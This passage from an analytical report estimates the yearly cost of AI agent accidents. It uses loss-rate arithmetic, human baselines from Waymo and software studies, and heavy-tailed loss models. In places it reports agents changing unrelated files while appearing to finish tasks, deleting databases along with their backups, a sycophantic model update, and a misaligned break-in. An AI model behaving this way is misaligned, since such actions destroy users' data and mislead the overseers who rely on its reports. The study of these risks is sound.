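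Any such rate also goes out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues could run 63 of their rebuilt incidents with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of runs with the hazard. The five earlier models caused harm in 15% to 35% of runs on the same incidents.

### Why a failed task is not yet a loss

An agent's mistake costs money only if nobody stops it and nobody can cheaply undo it. A developer may reject a bad change before it takes effect, restore an earlier version of a file or recover a database from a backup. The loss rate is therefore the rate of harmful attempts, times the share that nobody stops, times the share of those that nobody can cheaply undo. If agents attempt something harmful in 1 task out of 1,000, checks stop 90% of those attempts, and developers can cheaply undo 90% of the rest, then 1 task in 100,000 ends in a loss.

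Multiplying the shares this way works only if undo and backups reverse 90% of the mistakes that get past the checks. Those mistakes may be unusually hard to reverse, as at DataTalks.Club, where the snapshots disappeared along with the database. If undo and backups reversed only half of them, the loss rate would be 1 in 20,000, five times as high.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on safeguards. It covers about 1 million tool calls, which are single actions an agent takes through software. Of these calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls. The data cover only Anthropic's customers and don't show how often the safeguards work.

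A task can involve many calls, so its chance of including an irreversible action can be higher than the 0.8% for a single call. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 50 calls would have about a 33% chance of including at least one. But irreversible actions include sending emails to customers, most of which do no harm. People were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

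*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the cases with enough information to judge recovery, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. The 40% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all failures that cause permanent loss, because few people post about a file they quickly restored. The figures are more useful as a reminder that recovery itself can take a lot of work. A backup may turn a $50,000 loss into two days of work, and the yearly total should include those two days.

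### An illustrative yearly total

Suppose, using invented figures, that agents carry out 10 billion tasks in a year and that 1 in 100,000 causes a $2,000 loss. Those 100,000 losses total $200 million. Suppose also that another 1% of tasks go slightly wrong, and that someone spends ten minutes fixing each one, at a cost of $10. Those 100 million repairs add $1 billion, bringing the yearly total to $1.2 billion.

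In this example, the ten-minute repairs cost five times as much as the visible accidents, though nobody would report them to a database and few companies would notice them in their accounts. Tests suggest that such small errors are common. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks while still appearing to finish the job. Many unrequested changes are harmless, so the share that needs rework could be far lower, and the 1% in the example is only a round number.

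The table shows what happens to the $1.2 billion if one input is ten times lower or higher and the others stay the same.

| Input | Starting value | Total if ten times lower | Total if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 10 billion | $120 million | $12 billion |
| Share of tasks causing a loss | 1 in 100,000 | $1.02 billion | $3 billion |
| Cost per loss | $2,000 | $1.02 billion | $3 billion |
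| Share of tasks needing rework | 1% | $300 million | $10.2 billion |
| Cost of rework per task | $10 | $300 million | $10.2 billion |

If all five inputs are ten times too high, the true total is $1.2 million. If all are ten times too low, it is $1.2 trillion. That range is too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Mengesha and colleagues suggest treating each uncertain quantity as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and drawing the quantities independently. If each of the three inputs to the rework cost has a 95% chance of being within a factor of ten of its starting value, their product has a 95% chance of being within a factor of 10^√3, or about 54, of its starting value. The 95% range for the rework cost alone is therefore about $19 million to $54 billion.

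Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, and this one spans more than three. The example still helps show which inputs matter. Even its finding that rework costs more than accidents is fragile. Rework costs 10 cents per task and accidents cost 2 cents, so accidents would cost more than rework if they were more than five times as frequent or as expensive as assumed. The number of tasks doesn't affect this comparison.

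Checking the agents' work could cost more than either. If someone spends 30 seconds on each of the 10 billion tasks, at $60 an hour, checking costs $5 billion. This money is spent on preventing accidents, so it should be listed separately from the losses they cause. But a company that cuts back on checking to save money will probably see its loss rate rise.

### Published totals and the least known input

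Alfi and Cone said in March 2026 that nobody knew the true cost. If they were right, there is no sound published total to compare with the $1.2 billion. They and the technology company HCLTech drafted a framework for US financial firms that sorts incidents by type, cause, and direct or indirect impact, but they have not yet tested it with people in the industry. Trout and colleagues avoid estimating even an absolute incident rate, because their data sets measure such different things.

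The number of tasks should be the easiest of the five inputs to improve, since AI companies already record what their models do. But Anthropic says it can't reliably group its business customers' requests into sessions, which makes tasks hard to count. Wages and repair times would give a reasonable figure for the cost of rework.

The least known input is the share of ordinary tasks that cause a loss. It depends on how often agents meet a hazard and how often checks and backups then fail, and neither the tests nor the incident databases measure those rates in ordinary use. A company could estimate this share by drawing a random sample of finished tasks and asking, some weeks later, whether anyone had lost money or had to repair the work. The delay matters because 10% of users noticed the harm only later, among Zhong and colleagues' reports where the timing was known. The sample would also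 show how often tasks need rework, which affects the total more in this example.

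## Subtracting the accidents people would have had

The illustrative $1.2 billion is a gross total, so it includes losses that would have happened anyway. People doing the same work also delete data, misquote prices and crash cars, and ordinary software fails too. In July 2026 Microsoft released a fix for the servers in front of Outlook and Teams, and a bug in it went unnoticed for over three months before taking both services down in November. Microsoft said that AI agents were not involved, according to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026). *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) points out that a large disruption at AWS in October 2025 came from a defect in conventional automation, in code that AI had not written.

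The net accident cost subtracts what people would have lost on the same work. For one type of task:

net accident cost = (agents' tasks × agents' loss per task) − (tasks people would have done × people's loss per task)

If agents process 1 million invoices and lose an average of 20 cents on each, the gross cost is $200,000. If people would have lost an average of 30 cents on each of the same invoices, the net cost is minus $100,000.

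### What a fair comparison needs

The loss rates for agents and people have to cover the same tasks at the same difficulty. If a company gives its agents the well-specified jobs and leaves the awkward ones to its staff, the agents will look safer than they are. Mistakes also have to be reported equally thoroughly for both. An agent's actions usually leave a log, while an employee who quietly corrects a mistake may leave no trace, so agents look worse by comparison.

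A comparison of accidents by agents and people should account for human checking of both. If a reviewer reads everything an agent produces but nobody reads what a clerk produces, the agent's measured error rate is that of the agent and the reviewer together. The cost of using the agent should then include the reviewer's time.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes in open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically lower for changes with traces of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it.

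It can also be hard to tell whether a person or an AI made an error. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that developers often mix AI-generated and human-written code and don't always say which is which.

### Driving

Driving has the best data, because US rules require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, and police records cover many other crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has compared its own cars with human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers.

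Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, regardless of fault, and human drivers would have had about 1,023. The gross total is 182 crashes, and subtracting the crashes human drivers would have had gives a net total of minus 841. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected at the human rate.

Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the same areas. It counted only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis used, which excluded freeways. It then gave more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. Finally, it raised the human rate because the US road safety regulator estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about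 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74%.

The human crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the comparable human figure is crashed vehicles. Using the number of crashes instead would make human drivers look about 40% safer than they are.

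Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data others need to check it, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Its choice of human drivers for comparison raises a more serious question, because the benchmark includes people who were drunk or distracted. Waymo argues that the existing mix of drivers is the right standard for measuring a change from the status quo. That is reasonable if a driverless ride replaces an average car journey, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver. Waymo knows of no public data for comparing its cars with taxi drivers across a wide range of crashes. It also can't adjust for the time of day, because its figures for human mileage are yearly averages.

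The data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the drivers around them, but little of it applies to language-model agents. Waymo's cars do one job in a few cities, and the company tests each software release before putting it on the road. A business agent may do jobs as different as editing a database and issuing refunds, using tools that nobody has tested it with. Few companies have to report an agent's mistakes as thoroughly as Waymo has to report crashes.

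### Software

Software provides the closest comparisons for language-model agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The study measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes the company accepted, and covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, while the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

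He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair what AI had written. In the seven days after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. This suggests that developers submitting AI-written changes were busier in general, with little sign of extra repair work.

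These results are reassuring, but a revert is a poor stand-in for an accident. A defect that nobody notices leads to no revert, and a revert after a serious outage may count the same as one after a trivial change of mind. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. Code review also changed during the study. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The results therefore describe AI-written code under a new review process, and they might have been different under the old one.

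*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents with 4,027 by people, all from public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Within 90 days of merging, 11.5% of the human changes were followed by a revert, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ measurably from the human rate.

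So agents may not have a single error rate to compare with the human one. But nobody assigned the tasks at random, so Codex may have received easier work. The human changes all came from 810 repositories where agents were also active, but many of the agents' changes came from elsewhere. Kraishan identified reverts by searching for revert-style edits to the file each pull request changed most, so some of those reverts may have undone a different change.

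In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tracked 3.52 million code changes at Google over a year and compared AI-generated with human-written C++ code. The AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often, but engineers reverted them about 0.9 times as often. Most of the extra problems seem to have surfaced before release, and people spent time dealing with them. Reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before submitting the code.

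AI-generated code was also less efficient. Over the year, computing use grew about 5% more for mostly AI-written functions than for mostly human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more. Both are drawbacks of handing over the work, though neither is an accident. The revert and review figures are unadjusted, and the AI-generated changes were larger, with a median of 89 changed lines compared with 33. Tran and colleagues also grouped simple code completion with agents' work.

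### Evidence that AI-written code fails more

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) reports much worse results. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, analysed two years of data from 22,000 developers and compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Bugs per pull request were 28.7% higher in the high-use quarters, and monthly incidents, which include outages and security events, were 57.9% higher. Incidents are closer than reverts to what an accident total should measure.

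The design is weaker than that of He and colleagues, though, because Faros had no control group. If a team also grew or took on a harder product between the two periods, the comparison counts the resulting bugs as an effect of AI. Faros also reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If total incidents rose by only 57.9%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports 16.2% more merged pull requests per developer. The figures may come from different sets of teams, but until someone explains the difference, an analyst should leave the 242.7% out of a cost estimate. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the results are mainly about people working with AI tools.

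Some alarming survey figures have no human baseline. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 engineering leaders by Undo, which sells debugging tools. In the survey, 81% said their organisations had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. We can't tell from this whether AI made things worse, because we don't have the equivalent figure for human-written code, which could be just as high.

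A survey of 322 Japanese engineers, reported in the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Increases Engineer Workload and Software Defects in Japan* (2026), has the same gap, but it allows a rough estimate of the cost of checking. It found that 78.6% had encountered bugs caused by AI code and nearly 90% had more reviewing to do, often over three extra hours a week. At an assumed $60 an hour, three hours a week for 48 weeks comes to $8,640 per engineer per year, which for many firms could be more than the accidents cost.

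Taken together, the software studies don't support a large subtraction or a large addition. Revert rates look roughly similar for AI-written and human-written code, and people spend more time checking the AI-written code. It is still unclear whether serious incidents per change have risen.

### Customer service, accounting, law and medicine

Crash rates and revert rates can't stand in for error rates in other jobs. The Air Canada case shows that a chatbot misstated a refund policy, but it doesn't show how often the airline's staff did the same. To find out, a company could randomly assign incoming questions to staff or an agent, then have auditors check the answers without knowing who wrote them. The same design would work for invoices or routine contracts if the auditors wait long enough for errors to surface.

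The auditors would also have to estimate how much harm each error does. Suppose that a clinic's staff make 20 mistakes in every 1,000 patient summaries, mostly misspelt names, and an agent makes 10, mostly missed allergies. The agent could do far more harm despite making half as many mistakes.

### When the error rate falls and accidents double

Agents make many tasks cheaper, so people request more of those tasks. Suppose a company's staff complete 1 million tasks a year and have 3 accidents per 1,000 tasks. The company then gives the work to agents, which have only 2 accidents per 1,000, but the number of tasks triples. Accidents double, from 3,000 to 6,000 a year.

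| | Accidents without agents | Accidents with agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1 million tasks people would have done | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 |
| The 2 million extra tasks | 0 | 4,000 | +4,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 6,000 | +3,000 |

People would have done only 1 million of the agents' 3 million tasks, so only the accidents they would have had on those tasks should be subtracted. They would have had 3,000 accidents and the agents had 6,000, a net increase of 3,000. If each accident costs $500, the net accident cost is $1.5 million. On all 3 million tasks, people would have had 9,000 accidents, which is a fair figure for comparing the quality of their work with the agents', but not for calculating the net cost, because people would never have done the other 2 million tasks.

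The company studied by He and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, a developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. The number of reverts therefore rose even though they became a smaller share of the work. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation of software teams, warns managers that a falling failure rate does not prove AI is helping unless the total number of failures also falls.

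Driverless taxis could have a volume effect too. Waymo's benchmark assumes that a person would have driven every mile. But if a cheap ride replaces a train journey, the passenger would not have travelled by car, so a human driver's crash risk should not be subtracted.

### Should the benefits of the extra work count?

In the example, the 2 million extra tasks cause $2 million of accident losses. If each task is worth more than $1 after its other costs, the extra work is worth doing despite the accidents. A company deciding whether to use agents should make that calculation.

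The benefits should still stay out of the accident total. Subtracting them would turn a measure of harm into a measure of whether agents are worthwhile, which couldn't be fairly compared with the expected harm from a catastrophe, because that figure has no benefits subtracted from it. The people who benefit may also be different from the people harmed. For example, a retailer gains from faster refunds, while a customer loses money from a wrong charge.

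Some benefits are themselves avoided losses, which makes it harder to separate benefits from losses. In November 2026 several US banks and the National Security Agency had outages. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked them to badly applied security patches. AI tools had been finding flaws faster than staff could safely fix them. Bank of America alone had hired 1,000 contractors for the work, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs rather than letting it collapse. An analyst could list the avoided break-ins separately, but nobody knows how many there were.

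Even if the net total were negative, there could still be accidents to prevent. Waymo's cars had about 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, yet a better braking system might prevent some of the 182 that happened. Similarly, a backup that saves a database from an agent is worth the whole loss it prevents, even if a person might have deleted the database instead. The net figure shows whether agents have made accidents more costly overall, but the gross figure is more useful for choosing safety measures because it shows how much loss there is to prevent.

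### How agents' errors differ from people's

Agents and people can make different kinds of errors even when their error rates are similar. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automated checkers on human and AI-generated code. In the Python samples, more than half of the human defects concerned interfaces, the points where parts of a program connect. Two of the three AI models had many more problems with the structure of their code. Most of the flagged problems would never cause an accident, but the difference suggests that reviewers who look for the usual human mistakes could miss an agent's.

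Agents also act quickly, often through routes that lack the safeguards built for people. At PocketOS, for example, the deletion skipped the delay built into the hosting company's dashboard. A person can make the same mistake, but somebody is more likely to notice it in time.

Responsibility is also less clear when an agent makes a mistake. An employer usually has to answer for an employee's mistake, but after an agent's mistake, the user, the business that deployed it, the maker of the product and the developer of the model can all blame one another. Forlini describes a similar problem with the November patches, where it was unclear whether the tools had overstated the danger, engineers had approved fixes without proper checks, or managers had pushed them to hurry. If nobody expects to be held responsible, nobody has much reason to prevent accidents or keep good records of them.

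Copies of an agent can also repeat one error many times. If a clerk misreads a refund rule, a colleague may read it correctly, but a thousand copies of an agent with the same instructions may all misread it until someone notices.

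## Modelling the rare large losses

The illustrative total of $200 million a year assumes 100,000 accident losses averaging $2,000 each. That average could come from losses all fairly close to $2,000, or from many losses of a few hundred dollars and a handful in the millions. The expected total is the same in both cases, but in the second, an analyst with a short record will probably miss the losses that matter most.

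### Thin tails and heavy tails

A loss distribution gives the probability that a single loss exceeds any given size, and its tail is the part that covers the large losses. In a thin-tailed distribution such as the exponential, each extra $1,000 of loss cuts the probability by the same factor, so very large losses practically never happen. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large losses become rarer much more slowly. The standard example is the Pareto distribution:

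P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

Here X is the loss, m is the smallest loss modelled, and α is the tail index. A loss ten times as large is 10^α times as rare, so a lower α means a heavier tail.

If the 100,000 losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $2,000, about five a year exceed $20,000 and none will ever exceed $200,000. If they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and the same mean, the minimum loss m is about $667. About 600 losses a year then exceed $20,000, 19 exceed $200,000, and one exceeds $2 million about every 20 months.

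When α is above 1, the mean of a Pareto distribution is αm/(α − 1). The largest 1% of losses start at m × 0.01^(−1/α), and their average is α/(α − 1) times that starting point. Multiplying this average by 1% and dividing by the overall mean gives the share of the total that comes from the largest 1% of losses:

share = 0.01^(1 − 1/α)

| Tail index α | How much rarer a loss ten times as large is | Mean loss if m = $1,000 | Share of the total from the largest 1% |
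|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | $2,000 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | $3,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 13 times | $11,000 | 66% |
| 1 | 10 times | Infinite | Not defined |
| 0.7 | 5 times | Infinite | Not defined |

At α = 1.1, an analyst who recorded every accident except the largest 1% would miss two-thirds of the cost.

### Why past averages run low

The mean can be infinite, even though nobody can lose an infinite amount of money, because the formula has no upper limit. At α = 1, losses between $10,000 and $100,000 are a tenth as common as losses between $1,000 and $10,000 but ten times as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean. Each higher tenfold range adds that amount again, so the total grows without limit. At α = 0.7, each range adds about twice as much as the one below it.

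Any real record of losses has a finite average, but Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that this can't rule out an infinite-mean model, because the average may keep rising as the record grows. It jumps with each new largest loss, so the average on any given day is little help in predicting future losses.

The average of recorded losses also tends to fall below the true mean when that mean is finite but the tail is heavy. With α = 1.1 and m = $1,000, the true mean is $11,000, and 70% of it comes from the largest 2% of losses. About 36% of records with 50 losses contain none that large, and the average in those records is typically about $3,400. A few other records contain a loss so large that their average is far above $11,000. An analyst usually has only one record and can't tell whether its average is too low or too high.

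Capping the losses keeps an infinite mean from dominating any cost-benefit comparison, but Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or even misleading results. With m = $1,000 and α = 1.5, capping each loss at $1 million lowers the mean only slightly, from $3,000 to about $2,940. With α = 0.7, the mean is about $24,000 if the cap is $1 million, $208,000 if it is $1 billion, and $835,000 if it is $100 billion. In that case the estimate depends mostly on the cap, so an analyst needs a reason for choosing it, such as the most money the agent can access.

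### Estimating the tail index

A common way to estimate α is the Hill estimator, which uses only the *k* largest losses. The analyst divides each of them by the smallest of the *k*, takes natural logarithms, adds them up, and divides *k* by the sum. For invented losses of $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $5,000 and $40,000, the logarithms add up to 7.09, so the estimate of α is 5/7.09, or about 0.71. Removing the $40,000 loss raises the estimate to 1.18, which changes the mean of the fitted distribution from infinite to finite.

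The analyst also has to choose *k*, usually by plotting the estimate for many values of *k* and looking for a stretch where it is stable. Chen and Wang suggest 1% to 5% of the sample as a rough guide, and their plot of wildfire-fighting costs in Alberta settles near 0.85 at about the top 5%. With 40 agent losses, 5% is two losses, which is far too few for a usable estimate.

An analyst could assume instead that all 40 losses follow a Pareto distribution. The standard error of α is then roughly α/√40, so an estimate of 1.1 has a 95% range of about 0.76 to 1.44. At the top of that range, the largest 1% of losses make up about a quarter of the total, and at the bottom the mean loss is infinite. Narrowing the range to ±0.1 would take about 465 losses. The cases collected earlier include fewer than ten published amounts, and some of those may be duplicates.

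More data wouldn't remove reporting bias. If journalists prefer to report large losses, the published losses will have a heavier tail than losses overall. If companies hide their worst accidents, the tail will look too thin. The Pareto shape may also be wrong. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions that nobody can be certain that a real data set comes from an infinite-mean model, even when such a model fits best.

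### Borrowing tails from other losses

There are too few agent losses to estimate a tail index from, so an analyst can borrow one from better-documented kinds of loss. Chen and Wang collect many published estimates. Moscadelli (2004) studied banks' operational losses, which come from failed processes, systems and people as well as outside events, and found indices between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two significantly so. For cyber losses, Eling and co-authors found indices of 0.6 to 0.7. Estimates for nuclear power accidents fall in the same range.

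Operational losses are probably the closer match to agent accidents, since they include ordinary mistakes, while many cyber losses come from attackers. Both kinds of loss suggest that an infinite-mean model is a serious possibility.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied cyber events that hit several organisations at once. They used an AI model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found over 150 such events, linked to more than 5,000 claims. A Pareto tail was a plausible fit to the event sizes. Their published exponent of 1.74 describes the probability density, so the tail index as defined here is 0.74, one less. Raising the size threshold tenfold therefore makes events above it about 5.5 times as rare.

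That index describes the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year, because the claims did not show full economic losses. It equals the index for dollars only if losses grow in proportion to victims. Henderson and colleagues also could not rule out a lognormal distribution, in which extreme events are rarer. They expect an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data, costing perhaps $200 billion, about once in 206 years. When they refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamplings of the data, the standard deviation of that figure was 621 years.

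The table applies two tails to the 100,000 yearly losses in the illustrative total. The lighter one has α = 1.5 and m = $667. The heavier one has α = 0.7 and m = $100, and it caps each loss at $100 billion.

| | Lighter tail (α = 1.5) | Heavier tail (α = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | About $1,060 | About $270 |
| Loss size exceeded about once a year | $1.4 million | $1.4 billion |
| Expected yearly total | $200 million | About $17 billion |
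| Time between losses above $100 billion | About 18 million years | About 20 years |

With the heavier tail, the typical accident costs less, but the expected total is more than 80 times as large. That total would reverse the earlier finding that small repairs, at $1 billion a year, cost more than accidents. Few of today's agents could plausibly lose a billion dollars in one accident, so the heavier column is best read as a warning against extrapolating too far. The borrowed indices describe the largest losses in each data set, and a single index may not hold from $100 to $100 billion.

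### When many agents fail together

One very large loss can consist of thousands of moderate ones with the same cause. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of an agent failure costing $1 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will usually be between $4 million and $16 million. If all the companies depend on one model that fails for everyone at once, the total is $1 billion in one year out of 100 and zero in the rest. A ten-year record would then have a 90% chance of showing no losses.

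The best-documented case of this kind is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which disrupted airlines, banking and health care, as Reuters reported. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. It counted 125 affected companies, with an average loss of $44 million.

The losses depended heavily on each company's industry. Airlines lost $143 million each on average, compared with $6 million for manufacturers. Health care and banking bore 57% of the loss but accounted for 20% of Fortune 500 revenue. Estimating the cost of a shared failure therefore requires knowing which industries use the product, as well as how many customers it has.

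Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. The analytics company CyberCube estimated the cyber insurance market's losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. An analyst who estimated rare large losses from insurance payments alone would miss most of the cost of this event.

Estimates of the outage's total cost differ by more than a factor of ten. Henderson and colleagues use $1.7 billion from Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, a study of past cyber catastrophes. That is less than Parametrix's figure for the Fortune 500 alone. Trout and colleagues put US losses at tens of billions of dollars. Depending on the estimate, the outage fell short of the $100 billion line by a factor of between a few and about 60. The largest events strongly affect a heavy-tailed estimate, so a disagreement this large about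 one of them is a serious problem.

Trout and colleagues see several ways for many AI agents to fail at once. Agents rely on the same few model providers and get roughly 60% of their computing, storage and networking from three cloud companies. A model update can also affect all users without causing an outage. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later after many users found the model sycophantic. If an update made agents too willing to approve refunds, many businesses could lose money before anyone noticed.

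There are safeguards against this. Trout and colleagues say that providers run several families of models with different weaknesses and that most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider. These backups should work well in an outage, which is easy to notice, but they help much less if the model keeps running and makes subtle mistakes. A provider can also withdraw a bad update centrally, without the one-by-one repairs that crashed computers may need, but that doesn't recover money that agents have already sent.

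Parametrix advises insurers not to model future cloud failures on the CrowdStrike outage alone, because it affected software on customers' own machines as well as in the cloud.

### When the risks rise together

A shared cause can also make one agent's accidents more frequent and more expensive. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models this with a formula from bank lending. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach.

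The simulation covered 500,000 customer sessions, each with 12 steps at which an agent could do harm. In 3% of sessions, an attack simultaneously raised the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cut the share of harm that could be recovered from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the blast radius by 2.5. Multiplying the averages of these three factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the actual average in the simulation was $1,775, about 2.1 times as much. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

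The direction of this error follows from the mathematics, because when factors rise together, the average of their product is larger than the product of their averages. But the size of the error depends on numbers that Nagaraj and Lee chose for illustration and say they did not calibrate to any real deployment. An expected loss of $1,775 per customer session, before any safeguards, is far more than most businesses would accept.

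The model also covers losses caused by an attacker, not by ordinary errors. An ordinary error can still affect several factors at once, as when one command at DataTalks.Club deleted both the database and its snapshots. The factors can also move in opposite directions. If companies supervise agents closely on jobs where failures are expensive and leave them alone on jobs where failures are cheap, most failures will be cheap, and multiplying the averages will overstate the loss.

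The basic formula used earlier avoids the problem if the analyst measures mean severity over actual losses. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of tasks on ordinary days, at $100 per failure, and on 20% of tasks on bad days, at $1,000 per failure. One day in ten is bad, and the number of tasks is the same every day. The average failure rate is 2.9%, and the average of the daily costs per failure is $190. Multiplying them gives an expected loss of $5.51 per task. But most failures happen on bad days, so the average cost of an actual failure is about $721, and the correct expected loss is $20.90 per task. Analysts therefore shouldn't apply the twofold correction automatically, but they should watch for this error when they take failure rates from one source and severity from another, as anyone estimating agent accidents today has to do.

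Nagaraj and Lee also simulated groups of agents. A single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover financial losses in 99% of cases. In a group of 256 independent agents, the reserve fell to $153 per agent, because most agents had no loss in any given period. When all 256 shared a model, the reserve was $782 per agent. Insurers would have to hold that reserve as capital, and most of it was for the possibility of agents failing together, since expected losses were only $59 per agent.

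### Fewer incidents, larger losses

Trout and colleagues argue that incidents per unit of use appear to have fallen by 80%, but that the largest losses are growing. They contrast Air Canada's refund policy with recent wrongful death suits, some of which they expect to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also point to the solar company Wolf River Electric, which was suing Google in 2025 and alleged that false statements from Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Finally, they cite Rabanser and colleagues' finding that agents' capabilities improved faster than their reliability.

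The proposed mechanism is plausible. As agents become more capable, companies give them more valuable work and wider access, so each remaining mistake can do more damage. For example, a company might let an agent handle payments because the agent rarely makes mistakes.

The examples are weaker evidence because none of them is an accident with an agent that took actions, and the recent ones are claims that courts have yet to decide. The largest loss on record would also tend to grow with the number of incidents, even if the tail stayed the same. If incidents grew 3.77-fold in two years, as Trout and colleagues' index suggests, the typical largest loss in a year would grow about 3.3 times with a constant α of 1.1 and about 6.7 times with a constant α of 0.7.

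Cyber losses are a partial counterexample. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts the total cost of cyber catastrophes from 1998 to 2024 at $326.4 billion after adjusting for inflation. Four recent events accounted for only $5.7 billion of that, which lowered the average from $14.8 billion to $13.1 billion per event. Catastrophes became more frequent but less severe, even as businesses came to depend far more on computers. Losses from agents might follow the same pattern if safeguards improve as quickly as agents' access grows.

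If the incident rate fell by 80%, the expected loss per use would still rise if the average loss grew more than fivefold. With the minimum loss m unchanged, a Pareto tail would have to thicken from α = 1.5 to about α = 1.07. The median loss would rise by only about 20%. Almost all users would see agents becoming safer, and the extra cost would come from accidents that most companies had never experienced.

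### Can accidents predict a misalignment catastrophe?

Extending the accident curve past $100 billion to estimate the chance of catastrophe is almost useless without a much better estimate of α. The two tails in the earlier table put a loss that large at about once in 18 million years and once in 20 years. Even with a perfect estimate of α, the curve would give the chance of catastrophic misalignment only if the same process produced both accidents and catastrophes.

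There is some reason to think the processes overlap. Earthquakes, wars and power cuts follow power laws over wide ranges, so we can learn about large events from small ones. Henderson and colleagues assume the same of cyber events. In their data, the four known catastrophes were all among the ten events with the most victims, as one would expect if catastrophes were larger versions of ordinary events. Agent accidents and misaligned acts also share some causes. An agent with excessive permissions, weak supervision and no working backup can do great damage whether it misreads a file or pursues an unwanted aim. The small misaligned acts already on record, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, resemble the feared catastrophe more closely than ordinary accidents do.

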